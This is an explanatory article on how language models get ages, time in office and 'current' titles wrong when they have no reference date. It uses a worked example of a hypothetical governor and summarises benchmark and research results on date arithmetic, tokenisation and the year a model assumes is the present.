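# Age, time in office and other date-dependent claims about people in language-model outputs

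## Claims about people that depend on today's date

Some statements about a person are true only for a time. "She is 54", "he has been governor for three years" and "the current chair of the board" all go out of date, usually without anyone correcting the text that contains them, while a date of birth or inauguration does not change. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text written up to a certain date, and people ask them questions for months or years afterwards. A politician's correct age depends on the day of the question, and the model has that day's date only if the user or the surrounding software supplies it.

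A *present-relative attribute* is a property of a person whose correct value depends on when someone states it. It is based on a *stored date* that does not change, such as a birth date, the start of a term or a wedding day. The *reference date* is the date for which the claim has to hold, normally the day the user asks. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a set of 6,172 test questions, calls such questions "present-anchored". For example, the answer to a question about the previous US president depends on when the user asks it, unlike the answer to a question about who was US president in 1970.

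A hypothetical governor was born on 14 September 1970 and took office on 20 March 2022. Users ask a model about her on 5 December 2026, and the model's training data end on 30 June 2025. She is 56 when they ask and has completed 4 years in office, but when the training data ended she was 54 and had completed 3. Her age rose by two and her completed years in office by one because the seventeen months between those dates included two of her birthdays but only one anniversary of her taking office.

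### How to count age and time in office

To get an age, subtract the birth year from the year of the reference date, and take off one more if this year's birthday has not yet come:

age = (reference year − birth year) − c

where c is 1 if the month and day of the reference date come before the month and day of birth, and 0 otherwise. For the governor on 5 December 2026 the sum is 2026 − 1970 − 0 = 56. On 30 June 2025 it was 2025 − 1970 − 1 = 54.

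Under section 9 of the Family Law Reform Act 1969, in *Part I Reduction of Age of Majority and Related Provisions*, a person reaches a new age at the start of their birthday, so the governor turns 56 at midnight whatever time she was born. Section 6 of Scotland's Age of Legal Capacity Act 1991, *Attainment of age*, has the same rule and adds that the birthday of a person born on 29 February falls on 1 March in non-leap years. The formula above gives the same result because 28 February comes before 29 February.

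Age can be counted by more than one rule. Park (2023), in *Koreans Becoming Younger*, describes three that were in use together in South Korea. The footballer Son Heung-min, born on 8 July 1992, was 30 on 1 January 2023 by the international rule. By traditional Korean age, which starts at one and goes up every New Year's Day, he was 32. He was 31 by "calendar age", which is the current year minus the birth year, whether or not the birthday has passed. South Korea made the international rule its general standard from 28 June 2023, but Park notes that some statutes, including the one on military service, kept calendar age. The governor's calendar age on 30 June 2025 would be 55 instead of 54, and a reader who saw only the number could not tell whether the writer had used calendar age or forgotten the birthday.

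A birth year alone does not determine a person's age, except on 31 December, when everyone born in the same year is the same age. Someone born in 1970 is either 55 or 56 on 5 December 2026. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, about 93 per cent of people born in 1970 have turned 56 by that date, whereas only about half had turned 55 by 30 June 2025. An age also leaves the birth year uncertain. If a newspaper correctly gives the governor's age as 54 on 30 June 2025, her birth year could be 1970 or 1971, and subtracting 54 from 2025 gives 1971 although she was born in 1970.

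Time in office follows the same formula, with the start of the term in place of the birth date: 2026 − 2022 − 0 = 4 completed years on 5 December 2026. It leaves more room for disagreement than age does. George Clinton, an early governor of New York, served 20 years, 11 months and 2 days in all, but his longest unbroken stretch was 17 years, 11 months and 2 days. When someone's service has a gap, "how long has he been governor?" can mean the total time served or the time since the latest start, and a fair answer has to make clear which.

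A day count depends on whether it includes the first day. The period from 20 March 2022 to 5 December 2026 is 1,721 days by subtraction and 1,722 if the first day is included. Inclusive counting adds two days for someone who served two separate terms, as Grover Cleveland did as US president. The choice affects the number of completed years on only one day each year, the day before the anniversary. On 19 March 2026, an inclusive count already gives the governor four full years. Wording makes a larger difference. On 5 December 2026 she has completed four years, is in her fifth, and has served about four years and eight and a half months, which many people would round to five.

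Graders sometimes allow off-by-one errors. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a paper on memory for AI agents, includes a prompt for a model that grades answers to questions about time. Under this prompt, an answer of 19 days passes when the correct figure is 18. That is reasonable for days, because two sound ways of counting them differ by one. But the allowance covers "days/weeks/months, etc.", and if the grading model took "etc." to include years, it would accept 55 for the governor's age.

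### Which claims depend on the date

Age and time in office can be calculated from a stored birth date or start date, a reference date and a counting rule. Both change on a schedule known in advance, until death ends the count of age or departure from office ends the count of tenure. If the governor had resigned on 1 February 2026, her time in office would stay at 3 completed years, while her age would keep rising. If she had instead died in office on 1 August 2026, both counts would have ended that day, and her age at death would be 55. The calculation alone cannot show whether either event has happened.

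Status words such as "current", "former" and "previous" change only when an event occurs. Meem and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation, an object, a start time and an end time. "Currently" refers to the object whose period includes the time of the question, and "before the current" refers to the object from the period immediately before that. A single change of office therefore makes two answers wrong. If the governor had left in January 2026, a model with data to June 2025 would probably name her as the current governor and her predecessor as the previous one. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example. For the year 2019, one of the paper's models named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve, though she had left the post in 2018, while another correctly named Jerome Powell.

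Superlatives also depend on other people. "The youngest serving governor" can become false when a younger person wins an election elsewhere, or true when a younger governor retires. Rankings by time served can change without any event. On 30 June 2025 Emmanuel Macron was the sixth-longest-serving president of France. He passed Albert Lebrun's 2,983 days in July 2025 and Jules Grévy's 3,228 days in March 2026, which made him fourth. Checking such a claim requires the stored dates of everyone in the comparison, not only the person named. "The youngest person ever to become US president", which is Theodore Roosevelt at 42, is more stable, because it compares ages at fixed events and only a new inauguration can change it.

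Phrases such as "recently married" or "newly elected" also depend on the date, but they have no agreed point at which they stop being true.

### Three inputs and three errors

Database designers have long had a rule against storing ages. The NHS Data Dictionary lists a patient's age as something a computer system can derive from the birth date. The rule also appears in lecture notes from Emory University, which cover all derived attributes and give redundancy as the reason not to store them. A stored age also becomes wrong at the person's next birthday. Journalists and biographers can't follow this rule because they print the age itself, which is correct on the day of publication. Language models learn from their text, so the training data contains birth dates and also many derived values from different years, often with no date beside them.

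To compute the governor's age, a model needs her birth date, a counting rule and a date to count up to, which should be the reference date. If the conversation doesn't supply the reference date, the model's output may still match some other date. That date is the *assumed present*, the date the model in effect treats as today when it makes the claim. The answer need not mention it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a date in two ways. They tested which verb tense a model prefers after a given year, and they asked it for the current year directly. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. The experiments were about calendar years, so they make it plausible that models use an old assumed present for people's ages but don't show that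 they do. An assumed year of 2025 would put the governor at 54 or 55.

Each input can go wrong, and each failure has its own name:

- An *arithmetic error* is a wrong result from correct dates. It includes a miscounted birthday.
- An *anchoring error* is a wrong result because the assumed present differs from the reference date.
- A *recall error* is a wrong result because the model's output rests on a wrong stored date, or leaves out a later event such as a death or resignation.

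The last definition covers both events in the training data and events that happened too late to be included. Giving the model today's date can correct an anchoring error, but it does not correct for a resignation that the model has no record of. In that case the date may make the answer worse, because the model counts more of the years since the resignation as time in office.

It is often impossible to tell from the answer alone which error a model made. If the model wrongly gives the governor's age as 55, at least four different errors or combinations of errors could have produced that answer, and another combination would produce the correct age.

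| What went wrong | Birth date used | Date taken as today | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: the present is late 2025 | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2025 | 2025 − 1970 | 55 |
| Arithmetic: the 2026 birthday counted as still to come | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2026 | 2026 − 1970 − 1 | 55 |
| Recall: the birth year is a year late | 14 Sept 1971 | 5 Dec 2026 | 2026 − 1971 | 55 |
| Anchoring and arithmetic: the present is the cutoff, with no birthday correction | 14 Sept 1970 | 30 June 2025 | 2025 − 1970 | 55 |
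| Recall and anchoring, cancelling out | 14 Sept 1969 | 5 Dec 2025 | 2025 − 1969 | 56 |

The cases need different remedies. Stating today's date would fix the first case and leave the second and third unchanged. In the last case, it would make a correct answer wrong. The model assumes that the date is late 2025 and the birth year is 1969, and it gets the correct age of 56 only because its two mistakes cancel out. If it corrected the date but kept the birth year, it would answer 57. A test that scores only final ages would mark 56 correct and 57 wrong, even though the model had fixed one of its mistakes.

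Her time in office gives a little more information. A model whose assumed date is late 2025 should give 3 completed years, while a mistake about her birthday or birth year would not change the correct answer of 4. But an age of 55 and 4 years in office do not rule out anchoring, because both were true from 20 March to 13 September 2026. To identify the cause, a grader also needs to ask about the stored date and today's date.

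### Cutoff, release and the day of the question

How large an anchoring error can grow depends on three dates that people easily confuse. The *training cutoff* is the latest date well represented in a model's training data, the *release date* is the day the developer makes the model available, and the *query date* is the day someone asks it something. Developers usually publish the training cutoff and the release date. The query date gets later each day for as long as people use the model.

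Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of both the model's training data and its reliable knowledge. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 and does not plan to retire it before 1 September 2027, when its information would be about fourteen months old. By then, everyone the model has information about who is still alive will have had at least one birthday since the end of June 2026, and roughly one in six will have had two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Older models can have far longer gaps. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs as early as August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, and warns that the models may lack information about later events.

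For the governor's model, the gap runs from 30 June 2025 to 5 December 2026. If the model computed every age as of its cutoff, its ages for living people would all be too low, by two years for the about 43 per cent with birthdays between 1 July and 5 December and by one year for the rest. No single correction would fix them all. Adding one year to every age would correct most of them but put the governor's at 55, still a year too low.

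Published cutoff dates deserve some caution. Anthropic gives separate dates for the end of the training data and the end of reliable knowledge. This makes sense because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data has less coverage of the last months before the cutoff. Records compiled by outsiders can be rough. A comparison of five models by Meem and colleagues lists two with unknown cutoffs and two others, Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5, with cutoffs later than their stated release dates. That can happen if a developer updates a model under the same name, but it may be a mistake. Either way, a researcher who relied on those dates could misjudge the gap.

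### Frozen, outdated and fabricated answers

A model may also produce an age without calculating it. For example, its training data might include a February 2024 profile that correctly gave the governor's age as 53. If the model repeats 53 in December 2026, the number is a *frozen value*, which is an age or duration repeated from training text and not computed from dates. Calculating from an old date can also produce an outdated age, but a model that does this with the right birth date should change its answer to 56 when told that today is 5 December 2026, while a model that repeats the profile stays at 53 because it isn't calculating the age.

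Frozen values can also be inconsistent with one another. A model might take the governor's age from the 2024 profile and her time in office from a spring 2025 article, and describe her as 53 with three years in office. She turned 54 on 14 September 2024 and completed her third year on 20 March 2025, so if the stored dates are right, no assumed current date can explain both values. The answer 55 cannot come from an accurate description of her current age in this model's training data, because she turned 55 after the cutoff.

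All these labels describe how an answer came about, but benchmarks, the standard question sets for scoring models, more often sort answers by whether they were ever true. An *outdated answer* was true at some earlier date but no longer is, while a *fabricated answer* was not true at any date up to the day of the question. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) applies nearly this scheme using Wikidata, a public, volunteer-edited database that gives start and end dates for many facts. One example is the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, whose club at the time was Al-Nassr. "Juventus" and "Real Madrid" count as outdated because he used to play for both, while "Lakers" counts as "irrelevant", the paper's term for an answer that is not on Wikidata's dated list. "Irrelevant" is close to "fabricated" but not identical, because it also covers answers that were once true but that volunteers never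 entered.

The scheme works well for clubs and offices. Ronaldo has played for only a handful of the clubs that a model could name, so a wrong answer that was once true points to old information rather than a random mistake. Such answers are also common, and they outnumbered irrelevant ones for 21 of the 24 models that Mousavi and colleagues tested. The scheme works much less well for ages. Every whole number from 0 to 55 was once the governor's age, so any answer that is too low counts as outdated, whatever caused the error. An answer of 55 gets the same label whether it comes from a false birth year of 1971 or from an old assumed present, even though in the first case the model used the correct current date. Only answers of 57 or more count as fabricated. These are more useful for diagnosis, because an assumed present in the past can make an age too low but never too high. If the model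 answers 57, it has the wrong birth date, made an arithmetic error, or assumed a current date that is still in the future.

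## Tests of date arithmetic with every date supplied

Researchers can rule out errors from misremembering the birth date or assuming the wrong current date by putting both dates in the question, as in "She was born on 14 September 1970 and today is 5 December 2026. How old is she?" A wrong answer then comes from misreading the question or miscalculating. The model's score is roughly a ceiling on its score when a date is missing, because each missing date adds another way to fail.

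### Day counts in Test of Time

In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) published a benchmark with a separate arithmetic part, ToT-Arithmetic. They collected a small set of questions from the web and from older benchmarks, and asked 15 annotators to add more. They then removed questions that focused on corner cases or needed extensive knowledge, such as a memorised calendar. They sorted the rest into seven types and turned each question into a small program that picks new values and computes the answer. They sampled 1,850 questions from these programs.

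| Question type | Number of questions | Claude 3 Sonnet (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to or subtract from a date or time | 350 | 58.6 | 76.3 | 71.1 |
| Put dates in order | 350 | 39.1 | 63.1 | 55.4 |
| Find the duration between two dates or times | 200 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Find a free slot in several schedules | 250 | 29.6 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
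| Convert between time zones | 100 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Trick questions | 250 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 41.2 |
| Combine several operations | 350 | 26.6 | 46.9 | 62.6 |

Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the kinds of mistake they made are now more useful than their scores. Duration questions, the hardest type, include some about age in days. In one, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model has to give Stella's age in days when William was 400 days old. She is 292 days older, so the answer is 692. A model that left out 29 February 2000 would get 691, and one that counted both birth dates would get 693.

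The most common wrong answer to a duration question was off by exactly one day. About 21 per cent of GPT-4's wrong duration answers and about 25 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were within a day of the right one. Even so, about two-thirds of all GPT-4's duration answers were wrong by more than a day. Fatemi and colleagues name leap years as one frequent cause of error. Another was counting in the wrong direction. The time from 11 February to 11 October 2002 is eight months, but a model would sometimes answer four, the number of months from October to the next February.

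Mistaking the order of two dates matters more for ages than miscounting by one day. One question gives Sam's birth date as 11 October 1996 and asks for his age in days on 25 February 2002. The answer is 1,963 days, or 5 in whole years. A model that got the order of February and October wrong could fail to subtract a year for the birthday Sam had not yet reached in 2002, and answer 6. A one-day error changes an age in whole years only when the reference date is right next to the birthday.

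Other results from the same benchmark suggest that arithmetic in whole years is much easier for models than arithmetic in days. In its second part, ToT-Semantic, models are given invented facts with start and end years and must work out, for example, how many years a relation between two entities lasted the second time it occurred. This is close to working out the length of a term of office. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 84.6 per cent of these questions right and GPT-4 Turbo 80.0 per cent, although they first had to find the right period in the list. Claude 3 Sonnet got only 41.4 per cent right.

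### Boundary cases in counting years

Fatemi and colleagues removed corner cases, so their scores are weak evidence of how well models account for birthdays. None of the other benchmarks below has a separate score for ages in whole years. A test of such ages would need carefully chosen dates. A model that always subtracted the birth year from the current year, without checking the birthday, would be right for about 93 per cent of people on 5 December, for almost nobody on 2 January, and for about half of people if the test spread its dates evenly over the year.

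The table uses the governor from the previous section, except in the 29 February row.

| Case | Stored date | Reference date | Correct answer | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday not yet reached | 14 Sept 1970 | 13 Sept 2026 | 55 | 56, from subtracting the years alone |
| Birthday today | 14 Sept 1970 | 14 Sept 2026 | 56 | 55, from treating the birthday as still to come |
| Born on 29 February | 29 Feb 1972 | 28 Feb 2026 | 53, if the birthday falls on 1 March | 54, if it falls on 28 February |
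| Age in days | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2026 | 20,536 | 20,522, from ignoring leap days |
| Years in office | 20 Mar 2022 | 5 Dec 2026 | 4 completed | 5, from counting the year in progress |

The first two cases are most useful together because each detects an error that the other misses. A model that only subtracts years gives the wrong age for the day before the birthday, while a model that takes off a year whenever the reference date is on or before the birthday gives the wrong age for the birthday itself.

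The age of a person born on 29 February is ambiguous only on 28 February in non-leap years. The age formula moves the birthday to 1 March in those years, while adding whole years with the Python library dateutil moves it to 28 February. A fair test has to state which rule it uses or avoid that day.

Converting an age in days to years can give the wrong age. Dividing the governor's age in days by 365 makes her 57 on 31 August 2027, two weeks early, because it ignores the 14 leap days in her life. Dividing by 365.25 is more accurate but still gives the wrong age on some birthdays. On 14 September 2023, the day she turned 53, she was 19,358 days old, which gives 52.999 and rounds down to 52.

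The correct number of years in office depends on how the question is worded. Someone who served from 2022 to 2026 could have served four years, by subtraction, or five, by counting calendar years. A grader who asks only "how many years?" should therefore not treat 5 as an arithmetic error. Fatemi and colleagues addressed this in ToT-Semantic by instructing the model, in their duration questions, to subtract the start time from the end time.

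### Dates split into tokens

Some errors may begin before any calculation, when software splits the date into pieces. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short strings of characters, and the splits often ignore the parts of a date. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, give the example of 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606. GPT-4o's tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, turns it into 102, 716 and 06, so that no token matches the month, the day or the year. They measure the damage with a *date fragmentation ratio*:

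F = 0.10s + 0.10d + 0.05(N − N₀) + 0.30θ

s is 1 if the split breaks up a year, month or day, and d is 1 if it loses the separators. N is the number of tokens, and N₀ is the number in a clean split. The last term, θ, is one minus the cosine similarity between the token counts of the two splits, so it grows as the counts differ more. A clean split scores 0, and GPT-4o's split of 10271606 scores 0.40.

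Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy fell as date fragmentation rose, with a correlation of −0.61. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5 per cent on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 61.7 per cent on dates before 2000. But older dates are probably rarer in training data, so fragmentation may not be the cause. The task was also limited to finding who or what a passage linked to a date, which involves no subtraction.

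Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested date arithmetic by translating 750 English questions into four other languages and writing each one in four date formats. In English, the fragmentation of dates into tokens hardly predicted accuracy (a correlation of −0.17), while in Hausa it predicted accuracy almost perfectly (−0.97). They suggest that split English dates are common enough in training data for models to learn to put them back together. Most of the models were small and had to answer without writing out their working, which should make damage from splitting easier to detect. Splitting is therefore a weak explanation for wrong ages in English, but a plausible one in languages with little training data.

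The order of day and month can be ambiguous however the tokeniser splits the date. *Date Fragments* includes the question "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" and accepts both 18 November 1997 and 17 December 1997, because 5/4 can mean 5 April or 4 May. If a person's birthday is written as 5/4, the two readings give different ages on 29 days of every year.

### Reasoning models without tools

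Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do much better than other models on hard date questions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a Time Arithmetic task that chains several questions together. One chain starts with a child's age in days and uses the answer to set how often two people return to a restaurant, so a one-day error at the start can make the final date wrong. DeepSeek R1 got 77.0 per cent of the task right and o3-mini, at its high setting, got 76.5 per cent. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 45.5 per cent. Kazemi and colleagues made every task harder until two reference models both scored below 70 per cent, so the models would score higher on a single subtraction.

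In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) tested later models separately on reading dates and on calculating with them. They criticise Test of Time because its single score combines these skills with understanding the story and formatting the answer. In their reading test, the model converts strings such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" into a standard format. GPT-5 scored between 89 and 98 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 between 70 and 92, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 82 and 90. Each figure is based on 100 dates, so small differences mean little. The strings are far messier than a normal birth date, and the best of six ordinary date-reading programs scored 36 per cent.

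In the calculation test, the model must add 250 days to a date, which always moves it into another month. Accuracy across the reading and calculation tests ranged from near zero to perfect, depending on the model and prompt. Only the leading commercial models were reliable on every task. Small models reached perfect scores on both skills after extra training on similar examples. This suggests that the failures come from too little training of this kind and that even a small model can learn the calculation.

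Work on ordinary arithmetic also suggests that short sums are safe. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small internal errors build up as a task gets longer, until one of them changes the output. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of plausible directions for an error, q. When q is 2 it simplifies to

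accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With an illustrative noise rate of 0.001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at a task length of 4, 67 per cent at 30 and 10 per cent at 100. The full formula fitted most of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but not those for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. The tests did not include dates, but 2026 − 1970 is a very short task by this measure of length.

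These results make arithmetic an unlikely explanation for most wrong ages in whole years when a current reasoning model has both dates and works out the answer. An age that is several years off almost certainly has another cause. An error of exactly one year could still come from misjudging whether the person's birthday has passed, which none of these studies measured separately. Day counts are more open to doubt because they depend on getting every month length and leap year right.

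### Calendar code

A model that can run code can leave the subtraction to a program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PAL* with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex turned each question into a short Python program, and Python computed the answer. On a set of date questions, Codex got 49.9 per cent right when it answered immediately, 64.8 per cent when it first wrote out its working in words, and 76.2 per cent when it wrote a program. Code can also catch impossible dates. Python's standard date functions stop with an error when given 29 February 2017, which never existed, while a model working in words can write that date down and carry on.

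Almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Python subtracts correctly, so most of the errors must have come from the programs that Codex wrote. The questions described dates indirectly, and Codex had to work out which date each description meant first. The same method scored 96.7 per cent on a counting task, where the program only had to list and add up objects.

Using code to calculate an age removes arithmetic errors only if the formula is right. A program that divides days by 365 will report the governor's age as 57 two weeks too early. Code also doesn't correct anchoring or recall errors, because even a correct program will give a wrong answer if the model writes the wrong dates into it.

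### Ages that nobody asked for

The questions in all these tests call for a calculation. A request for a short biography of the governor does not, and the model may write "the 54-year-old governor" without subtracting anything. A high score on date arithmetic shows that the model can do the calculation, but not how often it does so in the middle of a sentence. This could matter, since Codex got only half of the date questions right when it answered without any working. Even a model that never makes a mistake when given both dates could repeat an outdated figure from an old newspaper profile.

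## Experiments on which year a model takes to be the present

Researchers have to infer a model's assumed present from its behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far, using one test of verb tense and another that asks the model for the year. The results of the two tests nearly agree, except when someone tries to change the year the model assumes.

### The year implied by verb tense

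In the tense test, which they call the *associative task*, the model receives the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and the researchers read off the probability of each possible next word. After 1960 "was" should be far more likely than "will", and after 2040 it should be the other way round. They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future together, because English can use a present form for either, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The tense-based year is the first year y for which

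P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

Suppose the past forms have 60 per cent of the probability after "In 2023 there" and the other forms have 35 per cent, while after "In 2024 there" the past forms have 40 per cent and the other forms have 55. If the past forms also lead in every earlier year, the tense-based year is 2024. The five words together had over 90 per cent of the probability on average in every model, so other continuations could have little effect on the result.

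The test covered 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They had between 1 and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their training data ended between September 2020 and December 2023. On average, the tense-based year differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight and was one year late in one. For ages, an early year is worse than a late one because it adds to the gap between the cutoff and the day of the question. A model with data to June 2025 and a tense-based year of 2024 would give the governor's age as 53 or 54 if it based ages on that year.

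A version of the test that includes months is more useful for calculating ages, because the year alone does not show whether someone's birthday has passed. The models' average error was 0.75 years, but more than half of that came from OLMo2-7B, whose result of January 2029 was five years too late. The other twelve models were off by about five months on average.

The result held for six other openings and for twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019". It also closely followed the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each tense came after "In [year] there". The counts implied a present of 2020 in the first stage of training and 2024 in the second. Over the same two stages, the tense-based year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller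 OLMo2 model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. A model can therefore pick up this kind of present from millions of ordinary sentences, without any of them stating today's date.

Facts about people and events indicated the year less clearly. The researchers asked the OLMo2 models for the most recent holder of 18 titles and distinctions, including US president, British prime minister, German chancellor and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and noted the years in which each answer would have been right. The base models gave the answer that was right at their 2023 cutoff for only 4 per cent of prompts. They gave an outdated answer for 81 per cent and a name that had never been right for 15 per cent. After instruction training, the models declined to answer 54 per cent of the prompts and gave the 2023 answer to 25 per cent. These models are small, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger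 ones should recall more. Still, the same model can use verb tenses as if it were 2023 and name a prime minister from several years earlier, so a sentence about how long someone has held office could assume two different present years.

### The year a model states when asked

The *declarative task* consists of ten prompts that call for the current year, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year." Base models get unfinished sentences that also call for the current year. The declared year is the average of the answers, rounded to a whole year.

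Base models were bad at this. OLMo2-1B's tense-based year was 2023, but its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording (a standard deviation of 15 years). After the next training step, supervised fine-tuning on example instructions paired with good responses, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, and the average probability it gave to its answer rose from 6 to 60 per cent.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers repeated it with altered examples. They removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data and no years. The resulting model still gave a single year, but it was now 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year in the examples, the model's declared year was 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples determine what it is. A developer who reused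 old example conversations for a new model might give it an outdated declared year even if the rest of its training data was recent.

### Attempts to change both years

The simplest remedy is to state the year in the system prompt, the text that software puts before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave versions of OLMo2-1B the line "The current year is" followed by each of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. One version, fine-tuned with a line of this kind, stated the right year for 94.6 per cent of the targets, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right for only 1.7 per cent. For a version with ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7 per cent and 1.4 per cent.

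Two other methods, the fine-tuning on shifted years and weight editing, alter the model itself. The fine-tuning used eight different shifts. Weight editing changes selected numbers inside a trained model to replace a particular association. One set of edits targeted the declared year and another targeted verb tense. The table gives the tense-based year after each attempt.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing for the declared year | Editing for verb tense |
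|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

The first three methods brought the declared year to within one year of each of the eight targets. Only editing for verb tense reliably moved the tense-based year, but it left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

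The 1.7 per cent figure may understate how well prompting works in everyday use. Most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries away from 2023, whereas a model in ordinary use needs to move forward by one to three years. Under prompting, the tense-based year varied between 2019 and 2030. It was 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, but stayed at 2020 when the prompt gave 2017. Testing the few years just after the cutoff would be more informative about ages, but the researchers did not score those years separately.

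They repeated the prompting experiment on nine models from two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. In each model's full name, the number after "Gemma 3" or "Qwen 3.5" is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Declared year matches the prompt (% of targets) | Tense-based year matches the prompt (% of targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
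| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B show the split most clearly: their declared year always matched, but their tense-based year almost never did. Size does not explain the pattern. The largest Qwen model has the best tense score in the table, but the largest Gemma model does worse on both measures than the 12-billion-parameter one. In two of the smaller models, the tense-based year matched more often than the declared year. All of these are open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently.

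### What each year would predict about an age

None of these experiments asked for anyone's age, so they don't show whether an age in running prose follows the declared year or the tense-based one. Without a date in the prompt, the two would give nearly the same age, because both lie close to the cutoff. But suppose the system prompt says that today is 5 December 2026 and the user asks for a short profile of the governor. If her age follows the declared year, the profile should describe her as 56, with 4 completed years in office. If it follows a tense-based present that has stayed at the cutoff of 30 June 2025, she should be 54, with 3 completed years.

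Both kinds of behaviour seem plausible. A model that writes out the subtraction needs a number for the current year, and the declared year is the natural candidate. A phrase like "the 54-year-old governor" requires no such step, and the model may produce it from patterns in its training text, much as it produces "was" or "will". This argument rests only on resemblance, but an experiment to test it would be easy to run.

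An experimenter would have to rule out frozen values, because an age copied from an old article also stays the same when the date in the prompt changes. To avoid this problem, the prompt could introduce a fictional architect born on 3 May 1980 and ask for a profile as of 1 June 2026, 2028 and 2030. Ages of 46, 48 and 50 would mean that the model was using the stated dates. An age of 45 in all three profiles could not come from an old article about her, and would suggest that the model was taking 2025 as the present.

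### Estimating a training cutoff

All these comparisons need a cutoff date, and the one that a developer publishes may not describe all of the training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore estimated what they call an *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that best fits the model. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually follow. For a text of N tokens it is

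perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" used monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. It defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity. For three families of models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For RedPajama, a model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it gave 2019.

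Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons models learn outdated information. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers' software for removing repeated documents also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the newest one. If the article is about a politician, the old versions may describe an earlier job or a shorter time in office, which a model then has more chances to learn.

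Perplexity now looks like a poor way to estimate when a model's training data end. Across the same 13 base models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that it missed the cutoff by 2.71 years on average, about three times the error of the tense test. For OLMo2-7B it gave September 2018, more than five years too early. The method still shows which version of Wikipedia a model has learned best, which may matter more for facts about a person than the last date in the data.

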